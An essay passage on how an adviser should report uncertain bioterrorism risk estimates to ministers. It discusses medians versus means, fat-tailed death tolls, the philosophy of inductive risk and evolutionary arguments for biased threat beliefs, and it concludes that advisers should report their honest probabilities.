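The mean also has a weakness, because it depends on the upper tail, the part of the distribution people know least about. In the illustration, about 36 percent of the mean comes from the 5 percent of cases in which the risk exceeds 1.4 percent. If the adviser is sure the risk can't be higher than that and moves all those cases down to 1.4 percent, the mean falls to about 0.29 percent. That is still nearly double the median of 0.15 percent, so the adviser has reason to report more than the median even with a fair amount of doubt about the tail.

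She also has to average the number of attempts per year rather than the years between attempts. The simulated mean of 0.46 attempts a year is about one attempt every two years. Righetti also lists the average number of years per attempt, which is 47 because the simulations in which attempts are very rare have very long waits that raise the average. An adviser who reported "once in 47 years" would understate the rate about twentyfold.

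Using the median makes a larger difference to the estimated death toll. Righetti's figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic is close to the mean of a lognormal distribution with his interval of 0.1 to 10 million, whose median would be 1 million. His figure of 2,000 deaths a year is a median, although he calls it "expected deaths". If the distribution of annual deaths is also lognormal, its mean is about 8,000, close to the product of a 0.35 percent risk and 2.5 million deaths. An official who uses the 2,000 figure to set a prevention budget could therefore spend only a quarter of what the mean would justify, even if the estimates of the threat are correct.

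The 0.3 percent from the first survey is the median answer of 46 experts, and it doesn't directly measure how uncertain each of them was. Averaging their answers instead would give extreme ones a lot of influence, since a single expert who said 20 percent would add more than 0.4 percentage points to the average. The adviser should give such an answer some weight if she thinks the expert might know something, and can use the median to limit its effect if she thinks it was careless.

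### Taleb's objection

The calculations so far assume that a probability is worth reporting. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, doubts that it is when the harm has no typical size. A forecaster can be right about what will probably happen and still lose money by acting on it. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), Taleb describes a trader who said the market would probably go up but bet on its going down. The bet was consistent with his forecast because he thought a fall was less likely but would be very large if it came.

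The surveys of biorisk ask about yes-or-no events of this kind. An epidemic with 100,001 deaths and one with 50 million both count as "more than 100,000". How much this matters depends on the tail of the distribution. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that the toll exceeds x is proportional to x^−α, where a lower α means a fatter tail. The average toll among epidemics that exceed a threshold K is then

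K × α/(α − 1).

If epidemic deaths follow the "80/20" distribution, where α is about 1.16, epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people kill about 725,000 on average. For quantities that follow a bell curve, the average beyond a threshold far above the mean is only slightly higher than the threshold, so the simplification causes little error.

Taleb uses this to defend people whom psychologists have accused of overestimating rare dangers such as tornadoes and botulism. He argues that they may have included the severity of the event in their answers, because people do not necessarily separate severity from probability. Nixon and colleagues made a similar suggestion about doctors. Taleb also calculates the "corrected" probability that would make a fixed-size event as harmful on average as the real one. With an α of 1.1, it is 11 times the original, so 0.3 percent becomes 3.3 percent.

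This comes close to a mathematical case for inflating the estimate, but the corrected value cannot be a probability. In Taleb's table, an event with a 1 in 10 chance gets a corrected value of 1.1, or 110 percent. He has measured expected harm and expressed it in units of probability. An adviser can account for the same harm and leave her estimate unchanged if she uses the average death toll as the loss from a missed attack when she sets her threshold for acting. If the stockpile would save lives in proportion to the size of the epidemic, replacing 100,000 deaths with 725,000 lowers its threshold from 0.99 percent to about 0.14 percent. If it holds a fixed amount of equipment and would run out either way, the threshold hardly moves. Fat tails therefore strengthen the case for measures that stop an outbreak early more than the case for measures that protect a set number of people, a difference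 that a single corrected probability would hide.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, take the objection further. They cite earlier work in which two of them estimated that α for pandemic deaths is below 1. A Pareto distribution with an α that low has no finite mean, so the average of past pandemics doesn't converge as more are included. Even for the 80/20 distribution, they say, estimating the mean as reliably as 30 observations allow for a bell curve would take about 10^14 observations. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, repeats their rule of thumb that variables with an α of 2.5 or less are unpredictable in practice, but Cirillo wrote that part of the review, so it isn't independent support.

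A death toll cannot exceed the number of people alive, so its true mean is finite. But that mean depends heavily on how likely one thinks the very worst cases are. When Righetti compared published studies of epidemics, most implied an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths, and the range fell to between 0.4 and 1.1 million when he excluded events that kill more than 100 million people. Forecasters in the first survey thought human-caused epidemics of that size were far less likely than one of the historical studies implied. Nobody knows whether an engineered epidemic would follow the historical pattern.

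Taleb and colleagues conclude that uncertainty strengthens the case for precaution. Part of the reason is again the gap between the median and the mean. An outbreak that doubles ten times grows 1,024-fold. If it is equally likely to double eight or twelve times, it grows 2,176-fold on average, so uncertainty about the growth rate more than doubles the expected toll. For threats to survival that spread from person to person, Taleb and colleagues go beyond expected losses and demand "evidence of no harm" before anyone takes the risk.

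They accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, and limit this demand to systemic risks with fat tails. That limit does little to screen out frivolous claims about bioterrorism, since any imaginable engineered epidemic falls within it. Research restrictions might also have a fat tail if they delayed the vaccine for the next natural pandemic.

### The reply from Tetlock and colleagues

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo called superforecasting a "masquerade" that uses tournaments to assess extreme risks. Tetlock and colleagues reply that tournaments were never meant for that. The US intelligence community wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and Tetlock and colleagues see no need to choose between those answers and awareness of systemic risk. Tetlock and Taleb tried to combine the two approaches in a joint paper in 2013.

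Tetlock and colleagues' reply to Taleb uses signal detection theory to separate the forecasters' task of raising the ROC curve from the policymakers' task of choosing a point on it. In their view, Taleb is urging policymakers to accept more false alarms, which is a judgement about values and does not change the forecasters' task.

Tetlock and colleagues' illustrative figures also show why Taleb might be unimpressed. They give superforecasters a d' of about 1 and ordinary forecasters about 0.5 on tournament questions. To catch 84 percent of real threats, superforecasters would raise false alarms in 50 percent of innocent cases and ordinary forecasters in 67 percent. To catch 99 percent, the rates would be 90 and 96 percent. When a society will tolerate almost no misses, using better forecasters prevents few false alarms, and a d' of 1 may be optimistic for events this rare. Tetlock and colleagues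 concede that the usual measures of accuracy become unstable for such rare events, and point to newer ones designed for rare extremes.

Taleb too needs some idea of a claim's probability to dismiss it as frivolous. Tetlock and colleagues ask how improbable a worst-case story about genetically modified crops or a particle collider would have to be before he ignored it. Taleb and colleagues grant that the chance of exceeding a threshold is often much easier to estimate than the average size of the harm, but argue that this chance is useless on its own for managing risk.

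They are persuasive on that narrower point. A memo that gives ministers the probability of "an epidemic" but not its likely size leaves out most of what they need. The remedy is to report several probabilities, for example of more than 10,000, 1 million and 100 million deaths, and to estimate what each precaution would prevent in each case. Tetlock and colleagues likewise recommend asking forecasters for distributions of outcomes when forecasting catastrophes. Neither side gives the adviser a reason to report a probability of 10 percent when she believes it is 1 percent.

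### Using an interval

An adviser who accepted Righetti's figures and the lognormal illustration could write: "My estimate is 0.35 percent a year. I think there is an even chance that the underlying risk is below 0.15 percent, and about a 1 in 20 chance that it is above 1.4 percent." If ministers must decide now and cannot revisit the decision, they should compare the 0.35 percent with their threshold. The rest of the statement doesn't change that decision, but it helps with other decisions.

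The interval can help ministers decide whether more research is worth paying for. In the illustration, there is about a 7 percent chance that the underlying risk is above the stockpile's threshold of 0.99 percent. If ministers could learn the true figure before deciding, they would buy the stockpile in those cases, and the option to do so would save about 0.08 units on average. The stockpile itself costs 1 unit. For this decision alone, research is therefore worth at most 0.08 units, and real research would be worth less because it would reveal much less than the true figure. If the interval had the same mean but were narrow enough to lie wholly below the threshold, research would have almost no value.

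The interval also matters over long periods, because the same uncertainty carries over from year to year. The adviser who gives nine chances in ten to an annual risk of 0.1 percent and one in ten to 3 percent has a mean estimate of 0.39 percent. If she applied that mean to each of the next 50 years, she would put the chance of at least one attack at about 18 percent. Her beliefs actually imply about 12 percent, because in the high-risk case several attacks may fall in the same 50 years. Years without an attack should also lower her annual estimate, and do so faster the more weight she gave to the high-risk case.

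Ministers should expect published intervals to be too narrow. Righetti's comes from 100,000 simulations that vary the inputs of his model, so it doesn't reflect uncertainty about whether the model leaves something out. He asked his reviewers for separate overall judgements partly for this reason. He also warned them that people who multiply the probabilities of several stages tend to get estimates that are too low, because they forget that anyone who passes one stage is more likely to pass the next. The reviewers' combined interval hides how far apart they were, because its ends are the medians of the ends that individual reviewers gave. On some of the model's inputs, one reviewer's whole interval lay above another's.

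Some ministers will want to be more cautious and compare the upper end of the interval, rather than the mean, with their threshold. They are entitled to do that, and an interval lets them do it openly. The memo still gives 0.35 percent, and the minutes record that they chose to act as if the risk were 1.4 percent. If the adviser had put 1.4 percent in the memo instead, the ministers could not tell how much of the caution was hers.

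## The inductive-risk argument that values enter the evidence

To keep her own caution out of the memo, an adviser has to arrive at 0.35 percent without judging how bad it would be to be wrong. Many philosophers of science doubt that anyone can do this, arguing that scientists make such judgements whenever they decide that evidence is good enough, long before a minister compares a probability with a threshold.

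### Rudner's three premises

The best-known version of the argument is only six pages long. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began by setting aside some familiar reasons for saying that science depends on values: people have to decide to do science at all, they have to choose which problems to study, and they bring their preferences to work. His opponents could reply that these choices come before the scientific reasoning starts, or that the preferences are a flaw scientists should try to remove. Rudner wanted to show that value judgements are part of the reasoning itself. He had three premises:

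1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how serious, in ethical terms, a mistake would be.

If all three claims are true, scientists make ethical judgements as part of their job. Rudner used examples from quality control: we want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people, but we want less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

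The third premise is plausible for drugs and buckles, but it leads to an odd result for bioterrorism if "accept" means "believe". Suppose that wrongly rejecting the claim that an attack will come this year is 100 times as bad as wrongly accepting it. By the threshold formula, the adviser should accept the claim at any probability above 0.99 percent. At 1 percent, she would tell ministers that an attack is coming while thinking there is a 99 percent chance that it isn't. Rudner's drug example avoids this problem because caution there means demanding more evidence for a reassuring claim. Caution about bioterrorism likewise gives the adviser a reason to demand more evidence before accepting that no attack will come. But she doesn't therefore have to accept that one will, since she can accept neither claim.

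### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise. He granted that anyone who accepts hypotheses in Rudner's sense has to weigh the consequences of a mistake, and concluded that accepting hypotheses cannot be a scientist's job, because a scientist cannot know all the ways a hypothesis will be used.

In Jeffrey's example, a scientist's tests on a sample suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free from live virus. A physician wants to know whether to inoculate children with it, and a veterinarian whether to inoculate pet monkeys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability that the batch is free from live virus is 98 percent, and that the physician requires 99.9 percent and the veterinarian 95. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis, she misleads the physician. If she rejects it, the veterinarian throws away vaccine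 he had good reason to use. The strictest standard anyone might need would be too strict for everyone with less at stake. But if she tells them both that the probability is 98 percent, each can make the right decision.

Jeffrey also criticised minimax, the statistician Abraham Wald's rule that a decision-maker should choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Wald had shown that, under weak conditions, following this rule amounts to acting on the least favourable probabilities one could assume. In the running illustration, a minister who followed it would treat the risk of an attack as 0.99 percent when considering the stockpile and as 5 percent when considering the restrictions on research, since those are the probabilities at which his best option has the highest expected loss. Because the figure changes with the precaution under discussion, it cannot be an estimate of how likely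 an attack is. Jeffrey objected that minimax presupposes that Nature is sensitive to human likes and dislikes, though he allowed that extreme caution might suit some decisions.

Terrorists, unlike Nature, may choose an attack because of the harm it would do. An adviser with evidence of this can reasonably raise her estimate for the most harmful attacks. Her reason would be the evidence about the attackers, not the loss ratio.

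Rudner anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He wrote that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability p has accepted another hypothesis, the one that assigns this probability. She must therefore have decided that her evidence for this second hypothesis was strong enough, and that decision also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including hypotheses about probabilities. He considered Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, along with the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability. He also admitted that his account bears little resemblance to science as we know it. Physics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability.

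Douglas later argued that Jeffrey's answer leads to an endless regress, in which a scientist needs a probability for her probability, then a probability for that. Henschen replies in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that the regress soon stops in practice. In an experiment that tests whether a chemical causes cancer in rats, researchers can ask how probable the hypothesis is, then how far they trust their statistical assumptions, then how far they trust the diagnoses and the assignment of rats to groups. They give the last of these a probability, perhaps informally, and have no reason to go further.

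The adviser also has a simpler answer. Her 1 percent expresses how confident she is that an attack will come, and she can hold that confidence without first accepting a further fact about the world. She may have arrived at the number carelessly, though, and the more recent versions of Rudner's argument focus on how scientists arrive at their numbers.

### Belief, action and outright belief

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued, against both Rudner and Jeffrey, that scientists can accept hypotheses and remain neutral. In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984), he describes Rudner's side as holding that scientists accept hypotheses but cannot do so neutrally, and Jeffrey's side as preserving neutrality by denying that scientists accept hypotheses at all.

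He did this by distinguishing two senses of "accepting" a hypothesis, which are deciding to believe it and deciding to act as if it were true for some practical purpose. He argued that only the second requires a judgement about the harm a mistake would do. As Henschen explains Levi's account, a scientist who seeks only the truth must not prefer that one hypothesis be true rather than another, or treat one error as more serious than another. When the evidence is too weak to reject a hypothesis, she should suspend judgement instead of accepting it. She still has to choose how cautious to be, but Levi regarded that as caution about believing falsehoods, not about causing harm.

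The distinction removes the odd result for bioterrorism, because an adviser can recommend the stockpile, and so act as if an attack might well come, without believing that one will. Torsten Wilholt, who defends Rudner's conclusion, objects that Levi's picture of purely truth-seeking decisions is unrealistic. Henschen concedes much of this but argues that the considerations other than truth need not be ethical. Scientists may, for example, treat a false discovery as a worse error than a missed one because other researchers will build on the false one.

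Some epistemologists reject Levi's separation altogether. Jeremy Fantl, Matthew McGrath and Jason Stanley defend different forms of pragmatic encroachment, the view that practical stakes help determine what a person knows or may believe outright. Someone who remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays can usually take it for granted. But if she would lose her house by missing a payment, she should check first, even though her memory is just as good. Defenders of moral encroachment make a similar claim about moral stakes, such as the wrong of assuming something demeaning about a man on the basis of statistics.

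In most versions of the view, the stakes don't change degrees of belief. The adviser is 99 percent confident that there will be no attack next year, whether or not a decision depends on it. When nothing depends on it, the view allows her to believe outright that no attack will come. It doesn't allow this when ministers are considering the stockpile, because a 1 percent risk is just enough to make it a mistake to act as though no attack will come. Even then, the high stakes don't justify an outright belief that there will be an attack.

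A few philosophers go further, including Sarah Moss, who argues that moral considerations can also affect whether a degree of belief is justified. If Moss is right, an adviser might need better evidence to justify her estimate of 1 percent, but she would also need better evidence to justify an estimate of 10 percent.

### Douglas and the dioxin slides

Jeffrey's proposal is easiest to apply when a scientist already has her evidence and only has to say how strongly it supports a hypothesis. Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists risk harmful errors well before that point, when they design a study, classify what they observe and interpret the results. Her example is research on whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer.

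In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin for two years. The study, and especially its slides of liver tissue from female rats, became central to regulation. Robert Squire re-examined the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven pathologists did so again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three evaluations produced different numbers of tumours from the same slides. The seven pathologists used a new classification meant to make diagnoses clearer, but they still disagreed and settled them by majority vote.

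A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will overlook some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, which could lead to weak regulation and harm the public. Calling them all cancer would overcount cancers and make dioxin look more dangerous, which could impose needless costs on industry. Douglas concludes that pathologists have to weigh these consequences when they are unsure how to classify the tissue.

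Researchers usually keep such considerations out by hiding from the pathologists which rats received which dose. That could not fully work here, because the two higher doses had visibly damaged the livers. Most of the borderline growths were in rats given those doses, so the pathologists could tell which way a doubtful diagnosis would push the result.

Douglas finds the same problem in the choice of a significance level, the false-positive rate researchers are willing to accept. For a study of a given size, a stricter level means fewer false positives but more missed effects. Researchers can reduce both errors by using more animals, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. In a group of 50 rats, a dose that raised each rat's risk of cancer by one percentage point would have a 60 percent chance of causing no extra cases. Toxicologists also had to decide whether dioxin was harmless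 below some dose. Countries that assumed a safe dose existed allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

But Douglas argues that values, while they can affect how much evidence an uncertain scientist demands, cannot serve as evidence. She writes that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" is still a bad argument, inside science or outside it. When there is almost no chance of error, thinking about its consequences adds little.

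Henschen, drawing on the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, argues that the slides example doesn't refute Jeffrey. The pathologist can count the tumours twice, once counting every borderline growth as cancer and once counting none. The true number should lie between the two counts, and regulators can decide how to act on that range. This is a good answer if somebody records which growths were borderline. If the pathologist enters only "cancer" or "no cancer", people who use the data later can't tell which diagnoses were uncertain.

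The same remedy would work for a test of what people can do with an AI model. Suppose 40 people attempt a laboratory exercise, four clearly succeed and six produce results that the graders find hard to classify. The success rate is between 10 and 25 percent. If a grader passes all six because overlooking a dangerous model would be terrible, the grader will report 25 percent, and an official who reads that figure will probably take it as a measurement.

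### Putting a belief into official language

Even an adviser who has recorded every doubt of this kind still has to put her conclusion into a form that ministers can use. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revived Rudner's conclusion for scientists in this position. Steele accepted that critics had found real faults in his argument, and repaired it by generalising his assumption about the form in which scientists report their results. She also strengthened his claim about probabilities by distinguishing private decisions from public ones, since a scientist chooses what to tell a minister even if she does not choose what she privately believes.

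Values might enter that choice when official scales are coarse. A form might have three boxes for the annual risk: below 0.5 percent, from 0.5 to 5 percent, and above 5 percent. An adviser whose best estimate is about half a percent cannot tell whether the risk belongs in the first box or the second. If she ticks the first, ministers may read it as roughly 0.25 percent and do without the stockpile. If she ticks the second, they may read it as 2.75 percent and buy it. Neither answer would be a lie, and she cannot choose between them on the evidence alone.

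This is probably the strongest case for letting the stakes affect a reported probability, but they still do not justify ticking the higher box. An estimate of 0.5 percent is below the stockpile's threshold, so the lower box leads to the better decision. An adviser who ticked the higher box to be safe would be replacing ministers' aversion to missing an attack with a stronger one.

The form is also easy to improve. Officials could let the adviser write "about 0.5 percent" next to the box. Or they could draw the boundaries at 0.2, 0.99 and 5 percent, the thresholds for the three precautions in the illustration, so that two advisers who tick the same box always support the same decisions. Steele is right that somebody has to make a value judgement here, since those thresholds depend on losses, but the officials who design the form can make it before they know what the adviser believes.

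A scientist's public statements reach not only ministers but people with many different values, who usually cannot ask how much evidence she required before speaking. Stephen John, another philosopher of science, therefore argues that scientists should follow fixed standards of evidence in public communication, whatever the stakes of a particular topic. Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI gives novices real help in the laboratory, but announces that it does because overlooking such help would be so dangerous. Readers who assume that scientists state something as fact only when they are about 95 percent sure will greatly overestimate her evidence.

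A high fixed standard would prevent the adviser from asserting that a serious danger exists when its probability is 30 percent, even though a chance that high is well worth knowing about. She could still report the probability. John's standards for assertions therefore work best alongside Jeffrey's practice of reporting probabilities.

### Hedged reports and formal decision analysis

The philosopher Gregor Betz defends value-free science by arguing that a scientist who is unsure of a conclusion can qualify it until hardly any doubt remains, so that she no longer has to weigh the consequences of being wrong. For example, she could say that the annual risk probably lies between 0.02 and 1.4 percent instead of asserting that it is 0.15 percent.

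Wider hedges are safer but less useful. That interval includes the thresholds for both the monitoring team and the stockpile, so a minister given nothing else would not know whether to fund either. An interval from 0 to 100 percent could never be wrong, but it would be useless. The adviser has to decide how much usefulness to give up for safety, which at first sight brings back Rudner's problem.

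MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, argues that the whole debate depends on a poor model of how regulators assess risk. Rudner's followers picture a scientist who tests a hypothesis and then accepts or rejects it, but regulators mostly want to know how large a risk is and what would happen under each available policy. MacGillivray argues that assessors should therefore aim only to describe reality. They can use several models, vary the uncertain inputs and pass the results to a formal decision analysis, where the values are explicit. He also rejects the regress argument, because an uncertain probability reduces to a single probability, as when the adviser averages over a low and a high risk.

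He also asks what authority scientists have to decide which social harms matter more. In many fields, regulators' rules already specify which models to use and how to weigh different kinds of evidence, so an individual assessor has less freedom than Douglas's pathologists did. MacGillivray concedes that this moves the value judgements to the institutions that write the rules. He thinks this is more sensible because institutions have the time and authority to examine the consequences of error openly.

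Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply that formal methods do not remove the choices Rudner had in mind. An assessor who uses several models must still decide which ones and how many, which data are good enough to include, and when to stop looking for mistakes. Her statement that the probability is 1 percent is a further claim that could be wrong, and she can be more or less careful before she makes it. Hicks and colleagues add that exact personal probabilities are a simplification, because people's degrees of belief are often indeterminate.

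They accept that scientists should not impose their own values on the public. An assessor could instead use values that the public or its representatives endorse, such as an environmental agency's legal duty to protect human health, or consult the people affected. Hicks and colleagues compare the difficulty of doing this to that of getting informed consent from research subjects, which led institutions to set up training and review boards rather than give up on consent.

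Hicks and colleagues are right that no formula settles every choice in an analysis, but the implications for the adviser are fairly modest. If she tests a fifth model because a mistake would be costly, she gets a more reliable estimate, and she does not know in advance whether it will be higher or lower. The stakes become a problem when they determine which result she keeps. Suppose she tries one version of her model after another and stops as soon as one gives a risk above 0.99 percent. If each version has an independent 7 percent chance of doing so, there is about an even chance that at least one of the first ten will. She could describe the version she kept honestly and still mislead ministers if she did not tell them about the ones she discarded.

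David Frank takes a position between the two sides. He treats Jeffrey's proposal as an ideal that scientists can achieve where they can make their uncertainties explicit, but that has limits elsewhere. Righetti's model of lone-wolf attacks comes fairly close to the ideal, since he gives ranges for its inputs, and a reader who thinks fewer people would attempt an attack can substitute her own figure. The ideal is harder to reach for choices that nobody writes down, such as an analyst's decision about whether to leave a doubtful case out of a list of past attempts.

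### What the stakes may decide about AI and biology

The stakes can reasonably influence which studies people run. If overlooking a dangerous capability could lead to many deaths, funders have good reason to study whether AI models help people work with the most dangerous agents before they study minor hazards. Setting priorities this way does not bias the answers, as long as funders publish reassuring results as readily as alarming ones.

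The stakes can also affect which error rates researchers accept. Suppose a trial has 75 people in each of two groups, and 5 percent would succeed without an AI model and 12 percent with one. Researchers who use a one-sided test at the 5 percent significance level have about a 46 percent chance of detecting the difference. At the 20 percent level, the chance rises to about 76 percent, but they will raise a false alarm for one in five models that give no help. Someone who thinks missed capabilities are much worse than false alarms could reasonably prefer the looser test.

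That preference should not raise the resulting estimate. Suppose the researchers thought beforehand that there was a 10 percent chance of an effect of this size and a 90 percent chance of none. After a positive result at the 5 percent level, they should raise their probability to about 50 percent. After one at the 20 percent level, they should raise it only to about 30 percent, because the looser test gives more false positives. Researchers should therefore publish their error rates, just as a developer should report the pass mark of a capability test.

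When a company decides that a model has a dangerous capability, it may be accepting a hypothesis in either of Levi's senses. It may believe that the capability is present, or it may have decided to add safeguards as if it were. A company that writes "we are treating this model as if it had the capability" gives an accurate account of such a decision, while "this model has the capability" could overstate its evidence. (Company rules on capability levels often mix the two.)

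The most serious danger is passing an accepted claim on to the next stage of an analysis. Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 30 percent chance that current models already give graduates the help in Righetti's AI scenario, which would raise the annual risk from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. Her estimate should be 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.15, or about 0.4 percent. If she instead accepts the claim outright because the stakes are high, she reports 1.0 percent, which is just high enough to justify the stockpile, while 0.4 percent is too low.

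The error grows with each claim she accepts this way. Suppose three independent claims each have a 30 percent chance of being true, and each would double the risk if true. Averaging over them multiplies her estimate by 1.3 three times, or by about 2.2 in total, while accepting all three multiplies it by 8. She may sincerely believe the final number, and a colleague who checks her arithmetic won't find the error without asking how probable she thought each claim was when she accepted it. Reversing the burden of proof, as US officials did over Iraq's weapons, has a similar effect, because a claim then stands until somebody disproves it.

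The adviser can avoid this by carrying probabilities through the analysis and leaving acceptance to the end, when ministers choose what to do. Nobody can attach a probability to every small judgement in a long assessment, so for some of them she will have to pick an answer. For the few that change the result most, she can do the calculation both ways and show ministers the two figures.

None of the philosophers who defend Rudner's conclusion gives the adviser a reason to write 10 percent when she believes 1 percent. Rudner's reply to Jeffrey would, at most, oblige her to check her 1 percent more carefully before stating it, and he thought that scientists become more objective by being precise about their value judgements. Douglas rules out treating the wish for a conclusion as support for it. Steele's point that advice is a public act doesn't give the adviser a reason either. Someone could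 argue from it that she should judge her statement by its consequences, and that a false number might have better consequences than a true one. But that would be an argument for deceiving ministers in a good cause, and it wouldn't depend on inductive risk. Inductive risk comes from incomplete evidence, and the adviser already knows that her own estimate is 1 percent.

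## The evolutionary case for biased threat beliefs

A different argument for letting the stakes affect the probability estimate comes from evolution. If people overrate dangers because ancestors who did so were more likely to survive, overestimating a threat could be a useful adaptation rather than a mistake. Biologists can explain quite convincingly why animals and people often react to dangers that aren't there, but it is much less certain that the explanation requires false beliefs.

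### The smoke detector principle

Coughing, vomiting and panic do the body little harm compared with the harm they can prevent. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Randolph Nesse (2005) worked out how readily an animal should use defences like these. Suppose an impala hears a noise that could have come from a lion. It uses 300 kilocalories if it flees, whether or not a lion is there, and loses an average of 300,000 if it stays and is attacked. If fleeing gives complete protection, the impala should run whenever the probability of a lion is above 300/300,000, or 0.1 percent. This is the C/H rule from the stockpile example, with flight as the precaution.

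Fleeing at that threshold is a false alarm 999 times out of 1,000. Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with frequent false alarms from a smoke detector to avoid missing a fire. He recalls in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that he could not believe his calculations at first.

The figure of 999 applies only to noises that are just alarming enough to make the impala run. Louder noises are more often lions, so false alarms make up a smaller share of all flights. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, leaves this out when he repeats the argument for an animal that uses 100 calories to flee and loses the equivalent of 10,000 if it misses a predator. He concludes that 99 percent of responses will be false alarms. His earlier paper includes a fuller calculation. It assumes that a missed predator again does 1,000 times as much harm as a flight, that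 predators cause 10 percent of the alarming cues, and that the animal's d' is 2 or 4. The table applies these assumptions to 1,000 cues.

| Behaviour | Flights from harmless cues | Predators missed | Share of flights that are false alarms | Total cost in kilocalories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flee from every cue | 900 | 0 | 90 percent | 300,000 |
| Best criterion, d' = 2 | 821 | 0.04 | 89 percent | 288,000 |
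| Best criterion, d' = 4 | 185 | 0.07 | 65 percent | 108,000 |

With a d' of 2, nearly nine flights in ten are false alarms even when the animal uses the best possible criterion. It does only slightly better than an animal that runs from everything, because missing a predator is so harmful. An animal that never ran would lose 30 million kilocalories. By these figures, a higher d' cuts the total loss by more than 60 percent, although Nesse comments that it improves things "only a little" because most flights are still false alarms.

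Throughout the example, the impala estimates the odds accurately. It runs even when the chance of a lion is 0.1 percent because running takes little effort, not because it believes a lion is probably there.

### From frequent alarms to false beliefs

Haselton and Buss's error management theory holds that if one kind of error consistently did more harm than another over evolutionary time, selection should have favoured people who tended to make the less harmful one. The theory's supporters use it to explain why people expect an approaching sound to arrive sooner than it does, and why men overestimate women's sexual interest in them. Johnson (2013) defends such biases as adaptive and sees applications in public policy, such as deciding how large an earthquake a nuclear plant should withstand or when to act against a state that might be developing nuclear weapons. But both are questions about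 what to do, and a minister can answer them by lowering the threshold for action.

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, argue that the theory's supporters have not clearly separated biased behaviour from biased belief. They quote a 2006 article in which Haselton and Daniel Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true." That definition merges the two kinds of acceptance that Levi distinguished. Someone who buys fire insurance acts in some ways as if their house will burn down without believing that it will.

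McKay and Efferson illustrate the difference with the actor George Clooney. Suppose he minds a missed romance so much more than a slap in the face that he will approach any woman with at least a 1 percent chance of welcoming him. If he correctly believes that 2 percent of women would, he will approach every woman he meets and get slapped 98 percent of the time. An observer might think he overestimates his appeal, but his beliefs are accurate.

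Even a fairly modest loss ratio can produce this kind of lopsided behaviour. A person with accurate beliefs should act at a probability of 50 percent when the ratio is 1, about 9 percent when it is 10, and about 1 percent when it is 100, so most of the drop occurs between ratios of 1 and 10. McKay and Efferson say that if error management theory claims only this, it reduces to a version of expected utility theory, which economists have had since the 1940s.

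Behaviour is therefore poor evidence about belief. In McKay and Efferson's model, people become more cautious if they think a danger is more probable, if they think a miss would be worse, or if they become more confident that the two errors are not equally harmful. Someone who sees a government buying protective equipment can't tell whether ministers expect an attack or just consider the equipment cheap relative to the harm it could prevent.

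A false belief also does harm that a low threshold for acting avoids. If a pedestrian who hears a car approaching must misjudge its arrival, she does better to expect it too early than too late. She does better still to judge the time correctly and leave herself a few seconds to spare, like the official who ordered extra vaccine without changing her forecast of demand. A man who believes every woman is interested in him will miss no opportunities, but McKay and Efferson point out that chasing women who aren't interested will probably hurt him in other parts of life. An adviser who really believed the probability was 10 percent would have the same problem with the research restrictions.

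There is some evidence that people hold biased beliefs, but it is hard to interpret. In a 1982 study that McKay and Efferson describe, men and women watched the same conversations between strangers, and the male observers saw more sexual intent in the women who were talking than the female observers did. The difference may reflect bias in at least one group, or the groups may have come to the study with different expectations, each reasonable given their past experience.

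In another experiment, volunteers tried to predict the next item in a random series of hits and misses and behaved as though hits came in streaks. The researchers paid the same amount for every correct answer, so unequal costs could not explain the behaviour. But because the series was random, every way of guessing did equally well, so even someone who knew it was random could have guessed in streaks. McKay and Efferson suggest using a series in which a hit makes the next hit less likely. Predicting streaks would then lose people money, so doing it anyway would be much better evidence of a false belief.

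### When a false belief could help

McKay and Efferson argue that false beliefs could be adaptive if something prevented natural selection from giving people accurate ones. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) distinguish cognitive biases from biases in outcomes and hold that cognitive biases can be optimal. According to *Evolving beliefs*, Haselton, Buss and Johnson go further and argue that a false belief may produce useful behaviour more effectively than a cautious policy adopted by someone who knows the truth. These arguments help the adviser only if governments and AI companies face the constraints that could make a false belief useful.

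An animal might be unable to change the probability at which it acts. Suppose it flees only when it thinks a predator is more likely than not to be there. If failing to flee from a predator is 100 times as bad as fleeing needlessly, the animal would survive better if it perceived a 1 percent risk as just over 50 percent. Governments can usually change their thresholds instead. BioWatch officials tightened their criterion for a positive laboratory test, and ministers can set a different threshold for each precaution. An AI company can also rewrite safety rules it wrote itself. A junior official may lack the authority to change a threshold fixed in law, but someone else can change it.

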